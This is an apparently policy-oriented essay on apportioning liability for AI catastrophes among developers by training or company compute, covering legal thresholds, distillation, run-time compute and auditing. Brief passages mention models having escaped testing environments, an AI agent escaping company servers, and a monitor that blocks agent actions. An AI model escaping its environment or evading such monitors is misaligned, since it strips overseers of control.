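The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This total includes the compute used for pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning before release. Developers of such models have extra duties, including assessing and reducing the risks, but they can try to persuade the European Commission that their model is an exception. The Commission's guidelines let developers choose how to estimate the total, provided they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent.

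The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher, covering models whose training, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, used more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. An earlier version set that revenue threshold at $100 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states' laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also used 10^26 operations, combined with a test of whether the compute cost more than $100 million.

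All these thresholds only sort models into those that trigger duties and those that don't, so they require much less accurate compute figures than dividing a bill does. If a model used 3 × 10^26 FLOP and its developer reports half that, the model is still over California's threshold and the same duties apply. But if two firms each used 3 × 10^26 FLOP and one reports half, its share of the bill drops from 50 to 33 percent. Even the Commission's tolerance of 30 percent would be too loose. If two firms used equal compute, but one estimated 30 percent too low and the other 30 percent too high, they would pay $35 billion and $65 billion of a $100 billion bill.

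Dividing liability by each developer's share of compute avoids a problem with fixed thresholds, which cover more models as training compute grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028. A legislature that wants to cover only the leading models has to keep raising the threshold. A developer's share depends only on how its compute compares with that of other developers, so it stays the same if everyone's compute grows tenfold.

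If the law uses a threshold to decide which firms are liable and then divides the damages among them by compute, a firm just above the threshold can still escape liability by using slightly less compute. Suppose a firm trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and all the liable firms together, including this one, used 10^27. The firm would pay 11 percent of the damages, but it would pay nothing if it reduced the training run to 0.99 × 10^26 FLOP, just below California's threshold of 10^26.

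Governments currently have little means of checking the compute figures that developers report. *Flop Around and Find Out*, a post about estimating the size of training runs, says the thresholds in the EU and California "rest entirely on AI developers' self-reports". Dividing liability by compute would at least give firms a reason to police each other. Under a threshold, a developer loses nothing when a rival reports too little, and all developers may prefer lenient counting rules. When firms divide a fixed bill, every dollar that one avoids falls on the others. They could demand an audit, though they couldn't see each other's training records without one.

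### The arguments over compute

Heim and Koessler made the main case for compute as a regulatory measure in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). At the time, developers were getting more capable models mostly by training with more compute, so a large run was a reasonable warning of new and possibly dangerous abilities. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders can in principle check it against chip records. Revenue and user counts become available only once people are using the model.

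Training compute has advantages on two of the tests of a good base. A developer can work out its base before a run, and an auditor has physical evidence to examine, since a big run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. These advantages do not depend on the link between compute and capability.

But Heim and Koessler wanted compute to serve as a first filter. A high figure would prompt notification and closer study, which would help determine what safety measures a developer needed. They also wanted regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures over time. Their argument therefore gives little support to dividing liability by compute, where the figure directly determines what each firm pays, without closer study.

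In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Smaller models often outperformed older, larger ones, and better data, fine-tuning and tools such as web search could improve a model without much additional training compute. On this view, a fixed threshold would miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones.

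One could argue much more convincingly in 2024 than now that these were exceptions and that the most capable models still came from the largest training runs.

### More capability from less compute

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan added in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had been the largest contributor to recent progress. The figures include reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from Anthropic that backslashN (2026) relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*.

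Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied to backslashN that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more compute, and thought it likely that they had. But the disclosure does mean that a model can be at the frontier, at least for a time, without crossing California's threshold. The state's legislature had foreseen something similar, writing in SB 53 that models behind the frontier or from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risk too. The governor's November 2026 recommendations call for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow.

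It also casts doubt on how well outsiders can check compute without access to a firm's records. Nesov, who follows the subject closely, had estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models each started with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP of training. He now thinks several were below 10^26, which makes his earlier estimate for those models at least three times too high. If a firm's rivals had a combined training compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the firm would pay half the bill under the higher estimate and a quarter if the figure were 10^26.

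Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It improves as researchers find better model designs, training methods and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that never took the same tests. It estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer needs only about a sixth as much compute to match a model from the year before.

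Suppose Firm A trains a model with 6 units of compute, and a year later Firm B trains an equally capable one with 1 unit. The firms use the same safeguards and have the same kinds of customers, so the models are about equally dangerous. If liability is divided in proportion to training compute, B pays a seventh, although each firm should pay half.

| When Firm B matches Firm A's model | B's compute (A's is 6) | B's share | B's part of a $100 billion bill |
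|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time | 6 | 50% | $50 billion |
| One year later | 1 | 14% | $14 billion |
| Two years later | 0.17 | 3% | $3 billion |

Even if efficiency only tripled each year instead of increasing sixfold, B would still pay just 25 percent after one year.

The error goes the other way if B uses as much compute as A. With 6 units a year later, B can train a model that A would have needed 36 units to train, so B's model is probably much more capable. Dividing liability by compute would still give them equal shares.

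A legislature could try to fix this by adjusting for the date of training, counting each FLOP as six times as much as one from the year before. But the sixfold figure is an average, and firms keep many of their best methods secret, so the right adjustment would differ from firm to firm. It would also depend on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help large runs more than small ones. In its made-up example, a new design is equivalent to having 1.1 times the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP, but four times the compute at 10^25. A uniform adjustment based on the largest developers would therefore overcharge small ones.

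Dividing liability by training compute also gives firms a financial incentive to train more efficiently. Suppose a firm uses 30 percent of the industry's training compute, and each year there is a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion catastrophe that nobody can trace to a particular developer. If the firm finds a way to train equally capable models with half the compute, its share falls to about 18 percent and its expected cost falls by about $124 million a year. Its models are as dangerous as before, and its rivals pay the difference. The extra incentive may not change much, because the firm already had good reasons to want cheaper training, but it rewards progress that lets more developers build dangerous models.

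Training one model is also a small part of a leading developer's spending. If H100 chips rent for $2 an hour each and run at 40 percent of top speed, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Most of that paid for experiments, serving customers and other training.

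### Thinking longer

Training compute also leaves out the computing a model does while it works on a task. Many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and can often solve harder problems if they reason for longer. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. If it reasons for 100,000 tokens, it needs about 2 × 10^16 FLOP. The longer reasoning may produce a much better answer, but it doesn't change the model's training compute.

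Developers can substitute compute at run time for compute in training. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that, on some tasks, a developer could train with a tenth of the compute and make up the loss by using 10 to 100 times as much at run time. The extra run-time compute is expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but it may be affordable for an attacker who needs to find one flaw in the software that controls a power grid.

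OpenAI's early reasoning models suggest how much a developer can gain without a better pretrained model. According to Kaplan's figures, reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On Anthropic's index of general capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason at length. A careful count of training compute would include that reinforcement learning, but not the extra computing o1 does each time someone asks it a question.

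If liability depends on training compute alone, a developer can lower its share by training a smaller model and having it use more compute to answer each query. The law could also count this run-time compute, but the total would then depend on how much people use the model and couldn't be known before release. The developer of an open-weight model couldn't supply the figure, because most of that computing happens on other people's machines.

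## Distillation and borrowed capabilities

A developer can also produce a capable model with little training compute through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model.

The developer collects hard questions, has the teacher write out its reasoning and answers, and discards those that are wrong or hard to read. It then trains the student to predict the remaining text, token by token. Finding reasoning that works takes the most compute, and the teacher has already done that, so the student needs only a selection of good answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts.

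DeepSeek put together about 800,000 examples, mostly from an intermediate version of its R1 model, and used them to fine-tune six open-weight models made by Alibaba and Meta. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. For a student with 32 billion parameters, three passes over them take

6 × (32 × 10^9) × 3 × (4.3 × 10^9) ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP

which is less than a thousandth of the compute that went into pretraining the model underneath R1.

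Suppose one firm trains a teacher model with 100 units of compute, and another firm uses 5 units to train a student model on the teacher's outputs. If liability is divided by the compute each firm used itself, the student's developer pays 5/105 of the damages, or 4.8 percent. Whether that is too little depends on how much of the teacher's capability and how much of its cautious behavior the student has acquired.

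### How much carries over

Two of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini at math and coding, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). Distillation also worked better than training a small model with the same reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's tests, o1-mini scored 63.6 percent on a hard high school math contest and R1 scored 79.8 percent.

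DeepSeek's general-purpose model V3 is a student too, since an internal version of R1 wrote some of its training data. It came close to the released R1 on general knowledge but not on the hardest reasoning:

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| Math problems (MATH-500) | 90.2 | 97.3 |
| Math contest (AIME 2024) | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 36.2 | 65.9 |

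The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek deliberately kept V3's answers short. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes a cleaner test, in which the company trained an older model with and without R1's data. The data raised the model's score from 74.6 to 83.2 on the math problems and from 31.1 to 37.4 on programming. Its answers to the math problems also became twice as long, so some of the gain probably came from more computation at run time.

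AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) explains that distillation can preserve selected skills of a leading model in a smaller one, but can't reproduce everything the leading model can do. Which skills are preserved matters a lot for liability, because a student model that learned only to write code could be nearly as useful as its teacher to someone attacking a power grid.

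There is much less evidence on whether safeguards carry over. In a final round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid harmful answers, but it generated the reasoning examples for its students from a version that had not gone through that round. About 78 percent of the examples were math, code, science and logic, where a model rarely has a reason to refuse. DeepSeek's chatbot service also has a filter that uses a list of keywords and has V3 review conversations for risk. The filter is separate from the model, so a student trained on R1's answers doesn't acquire it.

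This suggests that safeguards carry over less well than abilities, but it doesn't show how often the students refuse dangerous requests. *Brief analysis* leaves the effect of distillation on a model's values to future research. If abilities do carry over better than safeguards, a student can be more dangerous than an equally capable teacher, and the 4.8 percent figure is even less accurate.

### Dividing the teacher's compute

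The obvious correction, adding the teacher's compute to the student's, counts the teacher's 100 units twice, once for each firm. The student's base becomes 105, and its developer pays 105/205, or 51 percent, of the damages.

The combined base can exceed the 105 units the two firms actually used because it is meant to be a proxy for danger, and copying a teacher doesn't make it less dangerous. If the student is as capable as the teacher and has equally good safeguards, the two models are equally dangerous, and each firm should pay about half.

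A legislature could avoid double counting by splitting the 100 units equally between the teacher and its students. With one student, the teacher's base is 50 and the student's is 55, so the student's developer pays 52 percent, about the same as under double counting. The two rules create different incentives when there are many students.

Say the teacher alone creates $1 billion of expected harm a year. Nine firms then distill it, using 5 units each, and every student is as dangerous as the teacher, so the expected harm rises to $10 billion. If the ten firms share all of it, their expected yearly bills are:

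| Rule | Teacher's developer | Each student's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own compute | $6.9 billion | $0.34 billion |
| Teacher's compute counted in full for every firm | $0.96 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Teacher's compute split equally among all ten | $0.69 billion | $1.03 billion |

Before the copying, the teacher's developer expected to pay $1 billion. If only each firm's own compute counts, copying raises that amount almost sevenfold, which gives the developer a strong reason to stop others from distilling its model. The students' developers pay for about a third of the harm they add, so they have too little reason to hold back. Counting the teacher's compute in full for everyone fixes the students' incentives, but the teacher's developer then pays nothing extra for letting nine firms copy its model. An equal split is worse, because the teacher's developer saves money when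 its model is copied.

The better way to divide liability between the developers depends partly on which of them can more easily prevent dangerous copying. The teacher model's developer can watch for suspicious accounts, while the student model's developer can decide what to copy and which safeguards to add.

Counting the teacher in full also means that a firm that trains on a thousand of the teacher's answers takes on the same 100 units as one that trains on a billion. Dividing the 100 units according to the tokens each student took would avoid this, but it would assign the students almost nothing. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that one Tencent model processed 14.7 trillion tokens in a week on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The examples DeepSeek used to teach its six students would be 0.03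 percent of that.

An auditor could instead estimate how much compute the student's developer would have needed without a teacher. If the student performs like a model that takes 60 units of compute to train, its base is 60 and its developer pays 37.5 percent. This method handles partial copying, and nobody has to prove which model the student learned from. But the base then measures ability, expressed in FLOP, and a developer could lower it by making its model do badly on the auditor's tests.

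### The $6 million model

V3 is the best-known example of a model trained cheaply. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, for 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pretraining made up almost all of this, and the later stages in which V3 learned from R1's data cost only about $10,000. The $5.576 million figure persuaded markets that frontier models could be built very cheaply (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

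The number of chip hours DeepSeek reported for V3 is plausible, though DeepSeek stated that the number excludes earlier research and experiments. The formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million chip hours for a model like V3, which is close to the reported number.

Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 to show how a narrow count can mislead. They argue that V3 relied heavily on distillation from the more powerful R1, and that its real cost was much greater than $6 million because that figure excluded R1's training. They want developers to count the training of a teacher model.

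DeepSeek's reports confirm that it used an internal version of R1 to train V3, but they also show that it built the released R1 on V3's pretrained base model and reused some of V3's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek later put the additional cost of R1 at $294,000, a figure Casper and colleagues did not have. Adding that to V3's reported cost gives $5.87 million, still less than $6 million. The internal version of R1 may have cost more or less than the released one, and DeepSeek has not described it in detail. But if V3's real cost was much higher than reported, the more likely reason is that the reported figure excludes research and experiments.

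The rule would overstate the total if it added the full cost of R1, including the shared base model, to the full cost of V3. The sum, about $11.4 million, counts the same pretraining run twice. In this case the double counting is an error because it occurs within one firm's measure of one model.

Counting the teacher's compute also makes little difference to V3's share. If DeepSeek and Meta divided a bill in proportion to the compute used for V3 and Llama 3.1 405B alone, DeepSeek would pay about 8.0 percent without R1's compute and 8.4 percent with it. Yet V3 did as well as Meta's model on general knowledge and much better on math. Most of the mismatch between DeepSeek's share and V3's performance must come from something other than R1's training, such as V3's more efficient design. A teacher's compute changes the shares much more when the teacher is far larger than the student, as in the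 example with 100 and 5 units.

When a firm distills its own model, an auditor can find both training runs in the same records. A rule that counts all of a firm's runs once already includes the teacher. One that counts only released models doesn't, so a developer could keep a large teacher in-house and release only its students. (It could also have a separate company train the teacher.)

### Buying outputs and taking them

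A firm that buys a rival's outputs has invoices, which help an auditor. Casper and colleagues would count the compute used to answer bought queries, and would estimate it from market prices if the seller doesn't disclose it. But they count only compute that a developer incurs through its own activities, purchases and partnerships, which seems to include running the rival's model but not training it. A teacher model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 9 × 10^20 FLOP to write 4.3 billion tokens. On that reading, the purchase adds about a thousandth of a unit to the student's 5, even if the teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train.

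When the rival has agreed to the sale, it matters less which of the two firms is liable for the teacher's compute, because the price can reflect the liability. A liable seller can charge more for outputs that will train a competitor, and a liable buyer will pay less for them. Either way, both firms have a reason to take the liability into account.

This does not work when a firm takes the outputs without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, though distillation itself is not illegal. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, all Chinese companies, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026),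 the agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from these models since at least late 2024, hidden their requests behind proxy services and shared subscriptions, and made distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless the next day. Its spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too. Chen and Li objected in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* that the agencies had provided no evidence. The agencies listed the models that each company had supposedly copied, but they didn't publish the records that would let an outsider check.

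They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the true cost of data taken from American models. Most of the models on their list for DeepSeek came out after the V3 report of December 2024, so they can't have contributed to V3, although they may have helped with later versions. The price of the tokens wouldn't change the figure much either. At an illustrative $10 per million, 5 billion tokens cost $50,000. The large cost DeepSeek would have avoided is the cost of developing the teacher models.

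DeepSeek has acknowledged that its pretraining data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, but denies deliberately adding such answers in the last phase of pretraining. That denial doesn't cover the later stages of training, when distillation usually happens. The web pages also complicate any rule that counts teacher models when dividing liability, because every developer that trains on the web trains on some of its rivals' output.

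Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, according to AsiaOne. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A few billion tokens were enough to improve DeepSeek's student models substantially, but token counts don't show how good the Chinese companies' models would have been without American outputs.

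A court dividing liability would have to resolve such disputes. In the example with one student, proof of distillation would cut the teacher developer's share from 95 to 49 percent if the teacher's compute counts in full for both firms. That would save the developer $46 billion on a $100 billion bill, so developers would have a reason to accuse their rivals. Some students may also belong to organizations that no liability scheme is likely to reach. Chinese military researchers have trained defense systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

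### Starting from an open-weight model

Developers can also borrow ability by downloading an open-weight model and training it further. Casper and colleagues would not count the compute used to make models and data that a developer gets free from others. Records of how these resources were made are often poor, and because anyone can use them, they give every developer a baseline ability without effort.

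The exemption can be large. Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, if the company used the 18 trillion tokens that DeepSeek reports for that model family. That is roughly 1,400 times the compute used to distill R1 into it. A startup that did the same distillation would have almost no base, although its model would depend on about as much pretraining compute as V3.

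For liability, the exemption is reasonable as long as the original developer's compute still counts. The startup is then liable for what it added, and Alibaba for the model it released. But if the law no longer counts the original model because of its age, or its developer can't pay, nobody covers the original developer's share. The exemption also rewards firms for building on other developers' models, whether or not that is safer than training their own.

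A developer could exploit the exemption by publishing its own half-finished model, downloading it again and counting only the remaining work. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators might still count a developer's own open releases from, for example, the six months before it starts on the new model. A firm could wait out that period, but the delay would help its rivals. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a rival could by then match the old model with about 40 percent of the compute. A rule that adds up all of a firm's models doesn't need this exception, because it already counts the published model.

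### Effects on the other bases

When a developer sells its model's outputs to another developer to train a student model, its revenue and tokens served rise, and so does its liability if either measure is used to divide it. Its company compute also rises, because it has to run the teacher model to produce the outputs. The same happens when the student's developer takes the outputs through disguised accounts, which can also inflate the teacher's user count, so the developer whose model was copied pays a slightly larger share because of the copying.

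The student's developer adds to its revenue or token base only when people pay for or use its model. If it serves as many tokens as the teacher's developer, each owes half under a token base, and no court has to determine where the student's abilities came from. If the student's developer publishes the model for others to run, or uses it only in-house, it may have no revenue or tokens to count, even if the model can do nearly everything its teacher can.

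## A company's total compute over time

Dividing liability by each company's total compute, rather than by the compute used for each model, would close the loophole of keeping a large teacher model in-house and releasing only the models trained on its outputs. The total would include compute used for experiments and for running finished models, as well as for training.

Counting a company's total compute also avoids several measurement problems. An auditor doesn't have to decide which of a firm's models is the largest, or whether a failed run contributed to a product. A developer gains less by training a smaller model that reasons for longer, as long as the model runs on computers the developer pays for. But a firm that distills a rival's model still reports only its own compute, and the developer of an open-weight model doesn't report the compute other people use to run it.

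### Regulating companies instead of models

The main argument for looking at the whole firm comes from a debate about regulation. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed that frontier AI laws cover large developers, whatever models they build.

They give examples of danger that no single model's training compute would reveal. Hundreds of small models can work on a task together. A company might have one model that acts skillfully on its own but knows little about biological weapons, and a weaker one that knows a lot about them. The two together could be more dangerous than either one. Other dangers have little to do with a model's properties. A foreign government could steal an algorithmic secret, or a company that vets applicants badly could hire a saboteur.

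Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, and American law regulates many financial firms by characteristics of the firm, such as size. Drugs, by contrast, seldom become riskier because of something their maker does after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

Their sample statute would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They also mention the option of counting only spending on compute. They expect a threshold for companies to need fewer updates than one for models, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their products do.

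One objection is that a developer could spread its spending over several legal entities so that none of them reaches $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already see through such arrangements in bankruptcy, labor and banking law, and that with so few firms at the frontier, the arrangement would be obvious. If many smaller firms behind the frontier could build a model that helps with a biological attack, a law for the biggest spenders would not cover them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this.

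Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal determines who has to follow the rules, not who pays for a catastrophe. Dividing liability in proportion to spending would match danger only if a firm spending $10 billion were about five times as dangerous as one spending $2 billion. A firm's computing budget also doesn't show how well it guards its secrets or vets its employees, although some of their best examples depend on those practices.

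One of their arguments does carry over to liability. If a law applied only to models with dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties. They would have the same reason if their share of liability rose whenever their own tests found something alarming. Dividing liability by total company compute avoids this, because compute doesn't depend on what the tests find.

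### Measuring a firm's compute from outside

Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company uses, though they can't count its floating-point operations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the research group makes these estimates for the largest developers. The group gives its results in H100 equivalents, converting other chips by their rated speed in 8-bit operations per second.

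In one method, Epoch AI multiplies the electrical power of a firm's data centers by the number of H100 equivalents that a megawatt can run. For Anthropic at the end of 2025, that means about 1,377 megawatts times 865 per megawatt, or 1.19 million H100 equivalents.

One way to estimate a company's total compute is from its cloud bills. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024 Anthropic was spending about $3.58 billion a year on rented computing, at roughly $1.95 per H100-hour. At 8,760 hours a year, that would pay for about 209,000 H100 equivalents running continuously.

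Neither method suits a lab such as Google DeepMind, whose parent company owns the chips. For such a lab, Epoch AI estimates how many chips the parent has bought, subtracts those it hasn't installed yet, and estimates what fraction of the rest the lab uses.

Epoch AI's estimates have wide margins of error. Its 90 percent range for Anthropic at the end of 2025 is 842,000 to 1.72 million H100 equivalents. The top of the range is about twice the bottom for Anthropic, 1.8 times for OpenAI, 2.5 times for Google DeepMind and 2.7 times for Meta's lab. If the other liable firms had exactly 4 million H100 equivalents between them, Anthropic would owe $17 billion of a $100 billion bill at the low end of its range and $30 billion at the high end.

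Power and spending can also give different estimates of a company's share of compute. Anthropic had roughly three-quarters as much power as OpenAI at the end of 2025, but spent only about 42 percent as much on cloud computing that year. If only these two firms shared liability, Anthropic would pay 42 percent based on power but 29 percent based on spending. The gap may exist because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year, or because its chips are cheaper. The power figure also comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and Epoch AI allowed for a larger error because OpenAI might be biased. Such bias would be a bigger concern if higher estimates of its rivals' compute reduced a firm's own liability.

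An auditor with legal powers could do much better. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips, so an auditor could compare each firm's reports with the records of the cloud companies that billed it. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Google and Meta would be harder to audit, because each company both owns its chips and decides how to use them. Both use large numbers of chips to recommend content and choose advertisements, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. A law that excluded this work would have to define frontier AI computing, and Epoch AI, which had to make the same distinction for its estimates, acknowledges that it isn't clean.

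The law would also have to decide how to count compute when a model runs on a partner's cloud service. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI counts the computing used when Amazon or Google sells access to Claude, because Anthropic pays for it. Epoch AI leaves out the equivalent computing at Microsoft, which OpenAI didn't pay for, but says that including it might raise OpenAI's total by about a quarter. An attacker can do the same damage with a model no matter who pays for the chips. A liability law should therefore treat both arrangements alike, or a developer could reduce the compute counted toward its share by rewriting a contract.

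All these estimates count chips on a particular date, so they don't measure a company's total compute over time. To calculate that, an auditor would also need to know how many hours the chips ran and how close they came to top speed. If 1.19 million H100s each ran for a year at 40 percent of 10^15 operations a second, they would do about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP in total, or 150 times California's threshold for a single model.

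### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its planned stock sale, contains some of the best public information on how a leading developer uses its compute. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this money went to research and development, with an estimated share of less than a third going to serving customers.

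The same spending can buy different amounts of compute, depending on the price. At $2 per H100-hour, $8.945 billion would pay for about 1.03 million H100s running throughout the half-year. At $1.50, it would pay for 1.37 million. Prices also differ between firms. Google designs many of its own chips and pays no cloud company's profit margin, and Epoch AI puts Google's cost at under $1 per H100-hour. If two firms each run a million H100s for a year, but one pays $1 an hour and the other pays $2, dividing liability between them by spending would assign the first firm a third instead of half. The law should count chip hours, adjusted for the type of chip, and use the dollar figures only as a check.

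The split between research and customer service matters because company compute counts both equally. Suppose two developers each use 30 units a year to serve customers, but Firm A uses 70 units for research and Firm B uses 20. Dividing liability by company compute would make Firm A pay two-thirds. If the danger comes entirely from customers who misuse the models, as in the attack on the electricity grid, and the models are equally risky, each firm should pay half. If a unit of research is as dangerous as a unit of service, two-thirds is right. Research clearly carries some danger, since models have escaped from their testing environments and firms run their newest models internally first. Its danger per FLOP relative to serving customers is unknown. Counting both equally is a guess, but leaving research out would ignore most of what Anthropic does with its chips.

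### Safety research

Casper and colleagues' proposed exemption for safety work could also apply to company compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

An exemption of that size would hardly change what a firm pays. Suppose a developer has 30 percent of the liable firms' compute and uses 70 percent of its own compute for research. If 6 percent of that research compute is exempt, and no other firm has anything to exempt, the developer's share falls from 30 to 29.1 percent. If all the firms do safety work in the same proportion, their shares don't change.

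Dividing liability by total compute wouldn't do much to encourage safety work either. If the developer moved enough compute from other research to double its safety work, its share would fall by another 0.9 percentage points. With a 1 percent chance each year of a $100 billion catastrophe, that would reduce its expected liability by about $9 million a year, but a firm with Anthropic's compute bill would have to move about $750 million worth of computing a year. As with training compute, the developer would gain far more by relabeling other research as safety work.

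Compute is also a poor measure of safety research. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models, so safety's share of compute doesn't show how much effort the company puts into it. A firm with excellent safety researchers but few chips for their experiments would gain almost nothing from an exemption for safety compute.

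Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organizations work inside the company and monitor such figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The evaluators could make the 6 percent figure more trustworthy, but they would still have to decide what counts as safety work. While the amounts are so small, a general exemption for safety research seems likely to cause disputes that outweigh its benefits.

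The case for exempting safeguards that run all the time is stronger. Anthropic has a system that checks what its AI agents are about to do and can stop them. In August 2026, it blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion agent decisions, IT之家 reports. Without an exemption, the compute used for such checks would raise the developer's base. An auditor can also identify a separate monitoring program more easily than the safety part of a research project.

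### How far back to count

A law that uses company compute has to say how far back the count goes. It could include everything a firm has ever done, but a FLOP from four years ago probably says less about present danger than one from last month. A formula can count older compute for less:

b = Σ c_t × δ^(T−t)

Here c_t is the firm's compute in year t, T is the year of measurement and δ is a number from 0 to 1. If δ is 0.5, last year's compute counts half as much as this year's, and compute from the year before that counts a quarter as much.

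Suppose an incumbent has used 100 units of compute a year for four years, and a newcomer has used 300 units, all in the latest year. With no discount, their bases are 400 and 300. With a discount factor of δ = 0.5, the incumbent's base is 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 = 187.5, while the newcomer's is still 300.

| δ | Incumbent's base | Newcomer's base | Incumbent's share | Newcomer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
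| 1 (no discount) | 400 | 300 | 57% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 295 | 300 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 187.5 | 300 | 38% | 62% |
| 1/6 | 120 | 300 | 29% | 71% |
| 0 (latest year only) | 100 | 300 | 25% | 75% |

The right δ depends on where the danger comes from. If an AI agent escapes from a company's servers, only the computing the company was doing at the time matters, and δ should be close to 0. If the danger comes from how capable a company's models are, δ could follow the rate at which training becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues estimate a sixfold improvement each year, which gives the 1/6 in the table.

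Open-weight models call for a much higher δ, because a model that could help an attacker at release may still be able to three years later. A firm's knowledge also lasts. If a thief steals training methods that it developed over several years, compute from all those years contributed to the danger. No single δ fits all these cases, so any value a legislature chose would divide liability better for some kinds of catastrophe than for others. A middle value such as 0.5 at least keeps some liability on a firm that releases a dangerous model and then stops developing AI.

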